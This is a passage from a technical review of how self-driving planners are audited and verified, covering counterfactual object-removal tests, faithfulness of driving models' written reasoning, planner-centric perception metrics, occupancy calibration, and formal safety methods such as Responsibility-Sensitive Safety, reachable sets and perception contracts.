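Recorded drives don't come with labels showing which objects a planner should ignore. Guo and colleagues therefore built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two deliberate faults. The planner brakes for roadside post boxes in all weather and for billboards only when it is sunny.

Each method was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged objects that are real faults) and recall (the share of real faults that the method flags).

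| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical relevance alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Instability alone | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

An auditor who uses only influence will flag the vehicle ahead as well as the post box, because the planner responds strongly to both. Using only relevance means flagging every roadside tree, even if the planner doesn't react to it. Combining the two measures removes most of these errors.

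This shows that the method works on the kind of fault it was designed to find. The faults involve objects that are clearly off the path, and CADET uses the same criterion to assign low relevance, so a high score was likely. F1 fell to 0.61 for a version of the planner that relied only weakly on the faults.

#### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a public camera-based planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing a physically relevant object changed the plan by an average of 4.6 per cent, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by an average of 4.8 per cent, so in single frames SparseDrive can respond as strongly to an irrelevant object as to a relevant one.

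The second comparison somewhat overstates the problem. It compares the strongest of roughly 40 irrelevant objects in each frame with the average of only 64 relevant objects in the whole test. The largest of 40 values will often be high even if most are close to zero.

CADET can also delete the flagged objects while the car drives. On SparseDrive, deleting them increased the average distance from the human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0 to 0.08 per cent. Guo and colleagues take the small differences as evidence that open-loop scores don't reflect what a planner depends on. Some of the flagged objects may instead have been useful to the planner, but 81 frames are too few to tell.

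#### What CADET can miss or misjudge

CADET's most serious gap is that it audits only what the system detected. If the detector misses a cyclist, the audit has no query to remove and no relevance to calculate, so it can find no problem just before a collision. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that relevance is defined only over what the detector reports.

A partly visible cyclist creates a different problem because CADET multiplies relevance by the detector's confidence. If the detector is only 30 per cent confident, urgency is 0.8 and the class weight is 1.2, relevance is 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.29. If the cyclist has an influence of 0.9 and instability is zero, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.29) = 0.64, and CADET flags a sensible reaction as a fault. Deleting flagged objects would then make the car stop reacting to the cyclist. Sadat and colleagues objected to detection thresholds because of this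 kind of loss.

The relevance formula also leaves out good reasons for caution other than a direct collision. A parked van that is off the path has a relevance near zero. A careful driver still slows down because somebody might come out from behind it. CADET could flag a planner that has learned to do the same.

CADET divides by the largest change in the frame, so some object always has an influence of 1. On a quiet road, that object could be a distant parked car whose removal moves the path by a centimetre. Requiring a minimum change, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do, would prevent CADET from flagging it.

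### Removing objects from camera images

When a planner has no list of objects to edit, the auditor has to erase an object, such as a cyclist, from the camera images by inpainting, in which an image generator replaces the object with plausible background. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from every camera view and frame where they appeared, because a single leftover view could reveal the object. They also rejected edits that left clues, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights.

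Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, ran a large audit of this kind on Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA. They erased objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes images and measured the average shift in the predicted path across 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. Removing buses shifted the path most, by 0.66 metres, followed among the common classes by trucks, traffic lights, people, and then cars at 0.35 metres. Removing a red light moved the path more than three times as far as removing a green one.

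Some results for individual objects were strange. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

However, these rankings are unreliable because Alpamayo samples its paths at random. When Panda and colleagues repeated the audit with three seeds, only about 40 per cent of the objects in the top three stayed there. The tennis racket might well have lost its place with more seeds. The averages for whole classes are more reliable because they combine many objects.

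Panda and colleagues also gave Alpamayo unusual input, a single still image with every camera except the front one blanked out, so the model may depend on different things in normal use.

Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal features before and after each removal. In Alpamayo, a language model processes the images and a separate network produces the path. They focused on the last position in the language model's sequence, where they expected the handoff between the two. In about 17 per cent of cases, removing the object changed the features at that position less than the median but affected the path's accuracy more than the median. They conclude that information can bypass this point. Because both comparisons are relative to the median, the 17 per cent is not an absolute rate. Still, the finding is a reason to test a supposed bottleneck with an edit rather than rely on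 a diagram.

### Written reasons as a readable layer

Some recent vision-language-action models for driving, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo series, write a reason in ordinary language before they produce a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". The text is easy to read and, unlike a map of occupied ground, gives a cause. But it is at best a partial input, because the part of the model that produces the path also receives the camera images.

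Models differ in how the text connects to the path. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its path in one sequence, so each step of the path can depend on the text. Alpamayo generates one sentence, and a separate network then produces the path from the language model's internal state. ORION passes its planner a learned summary instead of the written words. OmniDrive's planner doesn't use the written reasoning at all, so Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their tests.

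*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, proposes a standard much like the dependence test: removing a critical object from the written reasoning should change the path predictably. Manalu and colleagues tested this by keeping the images fixed while they deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

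A model might also react to rewording that doesn't change the meaning. The researchers therefore paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of each edit. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
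| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.39 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Deleting the text affected the plans of AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did. For ORION, reversing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. The AutoVLA and ORION figures come from nuScenes and the Alpamayo figures from NVIDIA's own recordings, but AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets.

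Alpamayo-1.5 was the most consistently sensitive to meaning. Removing the text hardly changed its path, presumably because the images were enough, but a false decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.09 metres at its end. This is a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, but two metres can be the difference between passing a van and hitting it. These distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction of the false decision.

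Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's unedited text matched its own path. When the text described a move to the left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. Part of the mismatch could come from the measurement, since a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

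AutoVLA's text therefore describes its path well but has little effect on it. The text and the path could both come from a common source, such as the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as input. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text does change the path, but the direction given in the text is a poor guide to where the car will go. An auditor needs to test separately whether the text describes the path accurately and whether the path depends on the text.

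The results for the text were more encouraging when the researchers edited the images. After they erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned that object. But the path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated decision from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same.

*CausalDriveBench* addresses the same question by comparing 13 models. Chembu and colleagues asked each model which objects were affecting the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not produce more accurate paths for the changed scenes. With so few models, the comparison could have detected only a strong relationship, and it can't show whether any one model uses its own reasoning.

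*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies whether software can compare the text with the path while the car is driving. This is difficult because the text describes movement relative to things in the scene, such as a stopped truck, whereas the path is a series of coordinates. This check could catch cases where Alpamayo-1.5's text gives one direction and its path goes the other. It would rarely flag AutoVLA, whose text and path usually agree even though rewriting the text barely changes the path.

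## Which errors in the representation change the plan?

A planner can respond correctly to everything in its readable layer and still hit a cyclist, because the layer can be wrong. An inspector can find some errors from the display alone, but can find others only by comparing it with an outside reference, such as the camera images.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) works with two basic classes of perception error, misdetection and measurement noise. An inspector needs a finer division:

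| Error | Example in the street scene | Trace in the display alone | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box for a visible cyclist | None, unless the box flickers on and off | Camera images or laser points |
| Phantom object | A box on empty road | Sometimes, for example if the box overlaps a building | Camera images or laser points |
| Wrong position or speed | The van drawn too close, or moving when parked | A speed error shows if the box's successive positions contradict it | A separate measurement |
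| Wrong class | The cyclist labelled as a pedestrian | Sometimes, if the size or speed doesn't fit | Camera images |
| Wrong forecast | The cyclist expected to stay by the kerb | None at the time, but later frames show where the cyclist went | Usually not needed |
| Object outside the label set | A ladder in the lane | None | Camera images or laser points |
| Hidden object | A cyclist still behind the van | None | Another viewpoint or a later frame |

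Most errors that can't be seen in the representation are omissions, and omissions make the car keep driving. When the representation shows an empty stretch of road, a reader can't tell whether the road is clear or the detector has failed.

Constant errors are also hard to see. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, ran published detectors on cars whose cameras differed from those used in training. One detector, trained with lower cameras, placed nearby vehicles at about 94 per cent of their true distance. It had also been trained on images half a second apart, and when it received ten images a second, it assigned parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second. An inspector could catch the speed error because the boxes stay still while the log records them as moving. The distance error is harder to catch because it hardly changes from frame to frame, so nothing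 in the display reveals it.

### Detection scores and danger

Researchers usually rank detectors by average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports, over a range of confidence thresholds. It counts all objects in a class equally, regardless of how much each one affects the plan.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by its effect on a plan. They run the same planner twice, once on the detected objects and once on the true ones, and measure how much its output changes. The planner is a network that gives a probability for each place the car could be at each of several future moments. They trained it on about 1.2 million recorded paths. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is:

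$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^{*}) \;\|\; p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat{o})\,\big)$$

Here $o^{*}$ is the record of true objects, $\hat{o}$ is the detector's version, and $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds from now. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the second distribution differs from the first, and is zero if they are identical.

Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90 per cent probability to stopping behind the cyclist and 10 per cent to driving past. If the detector misses the cyclist, the probabilities might swap, which adds 1.76 to the score. If it misses a parked car behind, the probabilities might change to 88 and 12 per cent, which adds 0.002.

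Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from recorded scenes to see which ones mattered. The penalty for missing a vehicle was higher when the vehicle was closer or faster, while the nuScenes Detection Score, a standard metric based partly on average precision, stayed about the same. They also placed phantom objects one metre square at points across the scene. The most damaging positions were mostly on the car's most likely path.

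In the worst case for one leading detector, it reported an object that wasn't there directly in front of the car, which made the truck ahead seem to be reversing. In its best case, it reported several pedestrians who weren't there, but they made no difference to the plan because the car was waiting at a light.

Philion and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL and the standard score disagreed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79 per cent of 730 responses. Some workers' comments suggest they misunderstood the task.

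*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and average precision broadly agree about which detectors are better, but diverge in dense traffic, at junctions, at high speed, in rain and at night. For one detector, average precision was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving at up to 2 metres per second, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35. Detections with nearly the same average precision therefore changed the plan about ten times as much once the car was moving.

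The idea also applies to forecasts. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) trains forecasting systems with the planner in mind and tests the effect on driving in a simulator.

But a large change in the plan isn't always dangerous. PKL penalises both a phantom object that makes the car stop needlessly and a missed detection that makes it hit a cyclist. The score also depends on the planner used to calculate it. If that planner ignores cyclists, a detector can miss every cyclist without getting a worse score. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does not rely on a planner, and instead estimates how much effort it would take to avoid the collision each error could cause.

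Some evidence also favours ordinary detection scores. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, connected 16 detectors to the same planner and drove 36 routes with each in the CARLA simulator. The absolute correlation with the number of collisions was 0.903 for average precision and 0.770 for the average distance between plans made from detected objects and plans made from true objects. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation to 0.955.

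This result suggests that average precision is a good way to choose between detectors of clearly different quality. Half of the 16 were versions saved midway through training, and a detector that is better overall will usually be better at finding the vehicle in front. But an engineer can't use a correlation across detectors to work out how often a chosen detector misses a cyclist in the car's path. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and they compared plans by displacement in metres instead of PKL.

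Most detection errors have no effect on the plan. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, compared a low-compute detection mode with a fuller one on two published planners in 1,440 recorded situations. The choice of mode changed how far the plan was from the recorded path in 104 situations for one planner and 30 for the other. In over a third of those, the fuller mode seems to have moved the plan farther from that path.

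### Inserting objects that aren't there

When a planner takes a list of objects as input, an engineer can add an imaginary one and see whether the plan changes. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to decide where a car should look more closely, in a method called Decision-Guided Speculative Perception (DGSP).

The car first runs a detector on a small copy of the camera image. This gives a provisional list of objects, $S$, and a provisional action, $\pi(S)$. The software then works out where an additional object would change the action. These states form the decision-sensitivity field:

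$$Z(S) = \{\, x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S) \,\}$$

Here $o_x$ is a hypothetical object in state $x$, which consists of its distance, sideways position and time to collision. The field doesn't measure how likely an object is to be there, so it can cover areas where the detector found nothing.

The main test planner has three actions: keep speed, decelerate and brake hard. For each object within 1.2 metres of the car's line of travel, it calculates the deceleration needed to stop in time. The largest value determines the action, with thresholds at 1.0 and 3.5 metres per second squared.

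At 10 metres per second, stopping within $d$ metres takes a deceleration of $50/d$. If the road seems clear, a stationary object up to 50 metres ahead would change the action, so the field is a strip 50 metres long. If the car is already decelerating for something, only an object within about 14 metres would make it brake hard, so the strip shrinks to that length. If the car is already braking hard, the field is empty because no stronger action exists.

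An empty field is a problem if the car is braking hard for a phantom object. DGSP therefore also checks the support, a set of detections sufficient to justify the current action. It runs the detector at higher resolution on the parts of the image that cover the field and the support, updates the list and the action, and repeats until nothing is left to check.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the final action is the one the car would have chosen after high-resolution detection over the whole image, provided that four conditions hold:

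1. If objects outside the field can't change the action individually, they can't change it together.
2. Removing any detections outside the support leaves the action unchanged, even if one object from outside the field is added.
3. The detector finds the same objects in a crop as it does there in the whole image.
4. The crops contain every object in the field that whole-image detection would find.

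The first two conditions concern the planner, and they hold exactly for two classes of planner. In the first, the planner's action depends only on the most demanding object, as with the braking planner above. In the second, the planner chooses from a fixed set of paths and judges each path by its worst object. P3 fits neither class because it adds up costs over time and across types of road user. A pedestrian and a cyclist could therefore change its choice together, even if each is too unlikely to change it alone.

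The third and fourth conditions hold only approximately on real images. A crop can cut an object in half or remove context that the detector relies on, and the software doesn't check either condition while the car is driving.

On three sets of recordings, DGSP produced the same action as whole-image detection on 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames, using 22 to 27 per cent of the pixels. The low-resolution detector alone matched whole-image detection on 79 to 93 per cent of frames, since most frames require no braking. DGSP matched it on 95 to 96 per cent of the frames that require braking. When Pham Cong and colleagues artificially enforced the third and fourth conditions, overall agreement rose to between 99.7 and 99.9 per cent.

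A system can agree with high-resolution detection and still miss objects that require braking. On nuScenes, the whole-image system itself missed about 31 per cent of the episodes in which the labelled objects required braking. DGSP found 24 to 45 per cent of the pedestrians and cyclists who required braking and whom the low-resolution detector missed, depending on the dataset.

The field is still useful to an auditor because it shows where a missed object would change this planner's plan. But it also reflects the planner's faults. A cyclist waiting beside the van, two metres from the car's line of travel, is outside the braking planner's corridor. Adding that cyclist doesn't change the plan, so the field leaves the spot unmarked, although a careful driver would slow down. An auditor therefore has to compare the field with the places where the planner ought to react.

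The method needs an input that software can edit. It works with PDM-Closed, a published rule-based planner outside the two classes, but the guarantee does not apply to that planner. With a direct policy, engineers would have to edit the camera images for every position they wanted to test.

### Dividing faults between perception and the planner

An editable object list also lets engineers replace the detector's output with the true objects. If the car still fails, detection errors can't be the only cause.

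Zhu and colleagues did this with PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner, which generates paths with a learned model. Each planner drove 16-second simulated events built from a recorded drive through a city centre. An event succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and didn't stall. Each detector ran first as released, then with corrections for the new car's cameras.

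| Objects given to the planner | Average precision for vehicles | PDM-Closed success | Diffusion Planner success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | not applicable | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| StreamPETR, as released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| StreamPETR, corrected | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Sparse4D v3, as released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Sparse4D v3, corrected | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Autoware detector, as released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
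| Autoware detector, corrected | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

PDM-Closed failed on 10.3 per cent of events with the true objects and on 17.6 per cent with the corrected Autoware detector, so detection errors added a net 7.3 percentage points to its failure rate. With StreamPETR as released, they added 18.3 points. The corrections improved PDM-Closed's results with all three detectors, but by only 0.6 points with Sparse4D.

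Diffusion Planner failed on 43.2 per cent of events even when given the true objects, so a better detector can't be expected to remove most of those failures.

However, Diffusion Planner succeeded more often with four of the six imperfect inputs than with the true objects. Some of this may be chance. Detection errors may also have sometimes hidden objects that the planner would have reacted to badly. The difference between two success rates can therefore understate how many events failed because of the detector, since its errors may have helped in others. Rerunning each failed event with the true objects would show which failures the detector caused.

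The experiment was also limited because the other road users followed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. The "true" objects may contain errors too, because they came from laser-based detection and tracking, with a vision-language model reviewing the results.

Engineers can't run this comparison on a planner whose boxes are a side output.

### Road users that no sensor can see

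*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30 per cent of road users in nuScenes are completely unobservable at any given moment. Standard tests usually exclude objects with no laser or radar returns. A detector that stops reporting a cyclist as soon as they pass behind a van therefore loses no points, while one that keeps reporting the cyclist may be penalised for a false detection.

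Papais and colleagues filled in the missing labels by interpolating between the moments when each road user was visible, or by briefly extending its movement. This added about 400,000 boxes to the original 932,000. They then modified SparseDrive, the planner that Guo and colleagues audited with CADET, to carry each road user forward from the previous moment without needing new evidence from the images.

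Average precision on unobservable road users rose from 0 to 0.249 with the added memory and the new labels. The memory did not improve this score when the researchers trained the system on the standard labels, which suggests that the gap in those labels was part of the cause. SparseDrive with the new labels but without the memory reached only 0.021.

The planner was unchanged, but it now received the remembered road users. In an open-loop test, the average distance to the human driver's path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.08 to 0.07 per cent. On 600 samples where a hidden road user would come near the car's path, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08 per cent. One sample in 600 is 0.17 per cent, so this difference could come from a few moments of overlap.

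BeyondSight covers only road users that the car has already detected. If the cyclist was behind the van before the car turned into the street, BeyondSight has no earlier detection to use. P3's category for hidden road users could in principle cover this case by learning where people tend to emerge.

Memory can also introduce errors. If the cyclist stops behind the van, the system may keep moving the cyclist's remembered box forward, leaving it in the wrong place. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that remembered positions can go stale, and that their labels may not capture sudden stops or turns out of sight. BeyondSight also estimates whether each road user is observable. If the log includes that estimate, an inspector can tell a cyclist the car detected from one it remembered.

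### Objects without a label

P3 has no layer for a ladder in the lane, and adding more classes would help only with objects that somebody thought to label.

Laser data can avoid this problem because it includes evidence of which space is occupied. If a pulse returns from 30 metres away, the space along its path was empty and something solid was at the end. Later sweeps provide the same evidence about future moments, so a network can learn to forecast occupancy without anyone naming the objects. UnO and DIO, two occupancy models from Waabi, build on this kind of training. The network can then mark the ground under a ladder as occupied even if no ladder was ever labelled for it.

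A planner that receives occupancy without object classes can't give a cyclist more room than a traffic cone of similar width, or judge whether an object is a harmless plastic bag. Laser pulses don't pass through a van, so a lidar sweep provides no evidence about the ground behind the van until the car has moved far enough to scan it.

An auditor could compare the two kinds of layer. If the unlabelled layer shows an area as occupied but no class layer shows anything there, that would suggest a missed object or one outside the label set. Without the unlabelled layer, the auditor would see no sign of either.

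### Whether the probabilities are right

An occupancy map can also assign probabilities that are too high or too low. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 cells a 10 per cent chance of containing a cyclist, about 100 of them should contain one.

Common accuracy scores don't test whether the predicted probabilities are correct. *ReliOcc* (2024) criticizes the overlap between predicted and true occupied cells for this reason. *Safety-Oriented Pedestrian Motion and Scene Occupancy Forecasting* (2021) makes the same criticism of precision-recall curves, which show only how well a system ranks cells by how likely they are to be occupied. If a network halved every probability, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the curve.

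The planner's behavior could change, though. In the earlier example with invented weights, P3 slowed for a pedestrian when the probability exceeded 6.25 per cent. If the network reported half the correct probability, the car would not slow until the real one exceeded 12.5 per cent.

To check calibration, researchers sort predictions into groups by probability and compare each group's average with how often those cells were actually occupied. A plot of the two is a reliability diagram. *ReliOcc* uses a summary called the expected calibration error, which is the average gap across the groups, weighted by size:

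$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average probability}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$, and $n$ is the total.

Agro and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for several systems on Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. Systems that first detect objects and then forecast a few possible paths for each were overconfident about occupancy. Systems that predict occupancy directly were better calibrated. Agro and colleagues attribute this to the direct systems' ability to represent any pattern of uncertainty without first applying a detection threshold. This supports P3's choice of representation, but P3's own probabilities may still be too high because of how it selects its training cells.

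Good calibration over a whole dataset can also hide serious local errors. Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 cells a 10 per cent chance of containing a cyclist. Cyclists turn out to occupy 45 of the 900 cells on open road and 55 of the 100 cells beside parked vans. That makes 100 occupied cells in total, so the diagram shows perfect calibration, even though the true frequency beside the vans is 55 per cent. To find this error, engineers would need a separate diagram for cells next to parked vehicles, with enough recorded cyclists in those cells to make it reliable.

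## What can be proved once the representation is taken as correct?

Engineers can prove that a planner won't cause certain kinds of collision, provided that its readable layer is correct within stated limits. Showing that the car is safe also requires knowing how often the layer stays within those limits, which engineers can learn only by measuring perception.

The readable layer also makes the property easier to state, since "no collision" is simple to define in terms of positions and speeds but almost impossible to define in terms of pixels.

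In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Each image contains 216,000 numbers, but the network that reads it outputs only two, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. Staying on the taxiway then means keeping that distance within 8 metres. The paper notes that researchers have proved closed-loop safety for systems with simple sensor readings, but that such proofs become intractable when the input is an image.

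### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No driver can guarantee never being in a collision, because a car surrounded by traffic can't escape if another car swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision. Its rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), rely on stated assumptions about how badly other drivers may behave.

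The simplest rule covers one car following another. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car starts to brake only after its response time. The smallest safe distance between them is:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_{+}$$

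Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{accel}}$ during that time and then brakes by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car brakes by at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The brackets turn a negative result into zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and the rear car's response time is half a second. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared or less. The safe distance is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 metres.

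The proof is an induction over time. The rear car begins at a safe distance. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the car must start braking by the end of its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it stays stopped until the gap is safe. The formula for $d_{\min}$ ensures that this braking prevents a collision, so every dangerous period ends safely and the same argument applies to the next one. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates the highest acceleration that is safe with respect to each one and takes the lowest of these values as its limit.

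*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about continuous motion, to confirm that this car-following rule prevents collisions. It also derives monitors from the proven model to compare a simulated car's movements with the model's.

The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. A higher value is less likely to be exceeded, but it makes the car drive more timidly. In the extreme case, the car treats every vehicle ahead as already stopped, and the distance in the example grows to 17.35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

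The proof can still hold if the representation has a small error, because engineers can allow for it. Suppose the layer may overstate the front car's speed by up to 1 metre per second and its distance by up to 1 metre. If the layer gives a speed of 10 metres per second, the car plans for 9, which raises the safe distance to 12.3 metres. Adding 1 metre for the distance error makes it 13.3. But no margin helps with a vehicle that is missing from the layer, because there is no measured distance to compare with the safe distance.

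The representation also has to contain the quantities in the formula, which rules out P3's occupancy maps because they lack speeds.

### Reachable sets and a fallback manoeuvre

RSS reduces the street to distances along and across lanes. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses areas of ground instead. For each road user, the software calculates a reachable set, which contains every place that road user could occupy at each future moment within physical limits and the traffic rules assumed in the proof. The car may follow its intended path only if it also has a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that stays clear of all these sets.

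In the van scene, the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a hidden cyclist could ride into the lane just past the van, 20 metres ahead. The car checks its plan every half-second, so each plan consists of half a second of normal driving (5 metres) followed by a full stop (10 metres).

1. At 20 metres, the plan needs 15 metres, so the car may drive on.
2. At 15 metres, the plan needs exactly 15, so the car may drive on again.
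3. At 10 metres, the plan would need 15, so the car rejects it and carries out the stop that it checked half a second earlier, which takes exactly the 10 metres that are left.

A real system would leave a margin, and a good planner would slow down sooner. The guarantee comes from the order of the checks. The car always has a verified fallback, and it switches to a new plan only after verifying that plan's own fallback.

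This treatment of uncertainty is stricter than P3's, which can accept a small risk to the cyclist if safer plans score badly enough on other criteria. A reachable set contains every place the cyclist could be under the assumptions, however unlikely, so the planner can't trade the cyclist's safety for a smoother ride. This makes the planner more cautious, because the sets grow with every second of the forecast and can soon fill a narrow street.

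Both methods depend on where the readable layer puts other road users. If the layer wrongly shows the ground behind the van as visible and empty, the software calculates no reachable set there, and the car drives on at step 3.

### Checking a path before the car drives it

Engineers can apply the same tests to a path that another program proposes. A run-time checker compares the path with a readable view of the scene and looks for a verified fallback. If the path fails, the car carries out the last fallback that passed. This resembles Simplex, an older control design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complicated one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, cites Simplex along with several newer safety layers for cars.

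The checker doesn't depend on how the planner found the path, so it works just as well on a direct policy if the checker has its own readable view. Information about the cyclist can then shape the proposed path through unlabelled features, but the car can't follow that path until the checker has compared it with the readable view and approved it. A direct policy with such a checker can have the same conditional guarantee as a planner that reads every road user from a map.

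An auditor learns less from this arrangement than from a full bottleneck, because the log shows why the checker rejected a path but not why the planner proposed it. The checker's perception also has to fail separately from the planner's. If both use the same features, one error can make both miss the cyclist. Sadat and colleagues warned that engineers struggle to decide which of two perception systems to trust. A checker with a veto settles this in favour of the more cautious system, so the car will sometimes brake for objects that aren't there.

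*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) tested a weaker version on DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner. The software takes the planner's first choice and makes variants with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all the candidates against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest. It has no verified fallback if every candidate is bad.

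On NAVSIM, the number of scenes scoring zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. A scene scores zero if the car collides, leaves the permitted road area or badly disobeys the intended direction. Sural and Rajkumar also retrained the planner with safety penalties, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the checking step.

Nearly all the improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Zero scores that involved leaving the road area fell from 448 to 154, while other zero scores fell only from 205 to 186. The share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose only from 98.2 to 98.3 per cent. A likely reason is that the software got the edges of the road from the map but had to predict where other people would be.

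### Perception contracts

A proof that assumes the representation is correct needs a testable definition of "correct". Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues developed perception contracts for this purpose. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a contract as an over-approximation of the real perception system, at least over some part of the environment. For each true state, the contract allows a range of estimates, and the system's estimate should always fall within that range.

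A contract for the car might require that, in daylight, the reported distance to any vehicle 5 to 50 metres ahead is within 1 metre of the true distance. Engineers then prove that the car stays safe for every estimate the contract allows. They don't have to reason about the camera or the network, and can replace the network without redoing the proof if the new one meets the same contract.

According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, researchers have built contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car doesn't cross its lane boundaries. But the perception network and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex for a proof that the network satisfies the contract. Researchers check this only empirically, on a sample of recorded inputs and outputs, so the final safety claim is only as strong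 as the evidence from that sample.

The contract must be loose enough for the real network to satisfy and strict enough for the safety proof to work. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) adjusts contracts to both the data and the safety requirement, for an aircraft approaching a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. It identifies the conditions under which the aircraft can land safely and others, such as a low sun, that might break the guarantee. An operator could use these conditions to decide when not to fly.

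Engineers can also use a contract in the opposite direction while the vehicle is moving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes inverse perception contracts, which map an estimate to the range of true states that could have produced it. The controller can then act on the riskiest of those states. If the layer reports a van 15 metres ahead and the contract allows an error of 1 metre, the car brakes as if the van were 14 metres ahead.

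### The taxiing aircraft

Contracts set limits that perception should never exceed. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead accept that the network will often be wrong and calculate how likely its errors are to lead to an accident.

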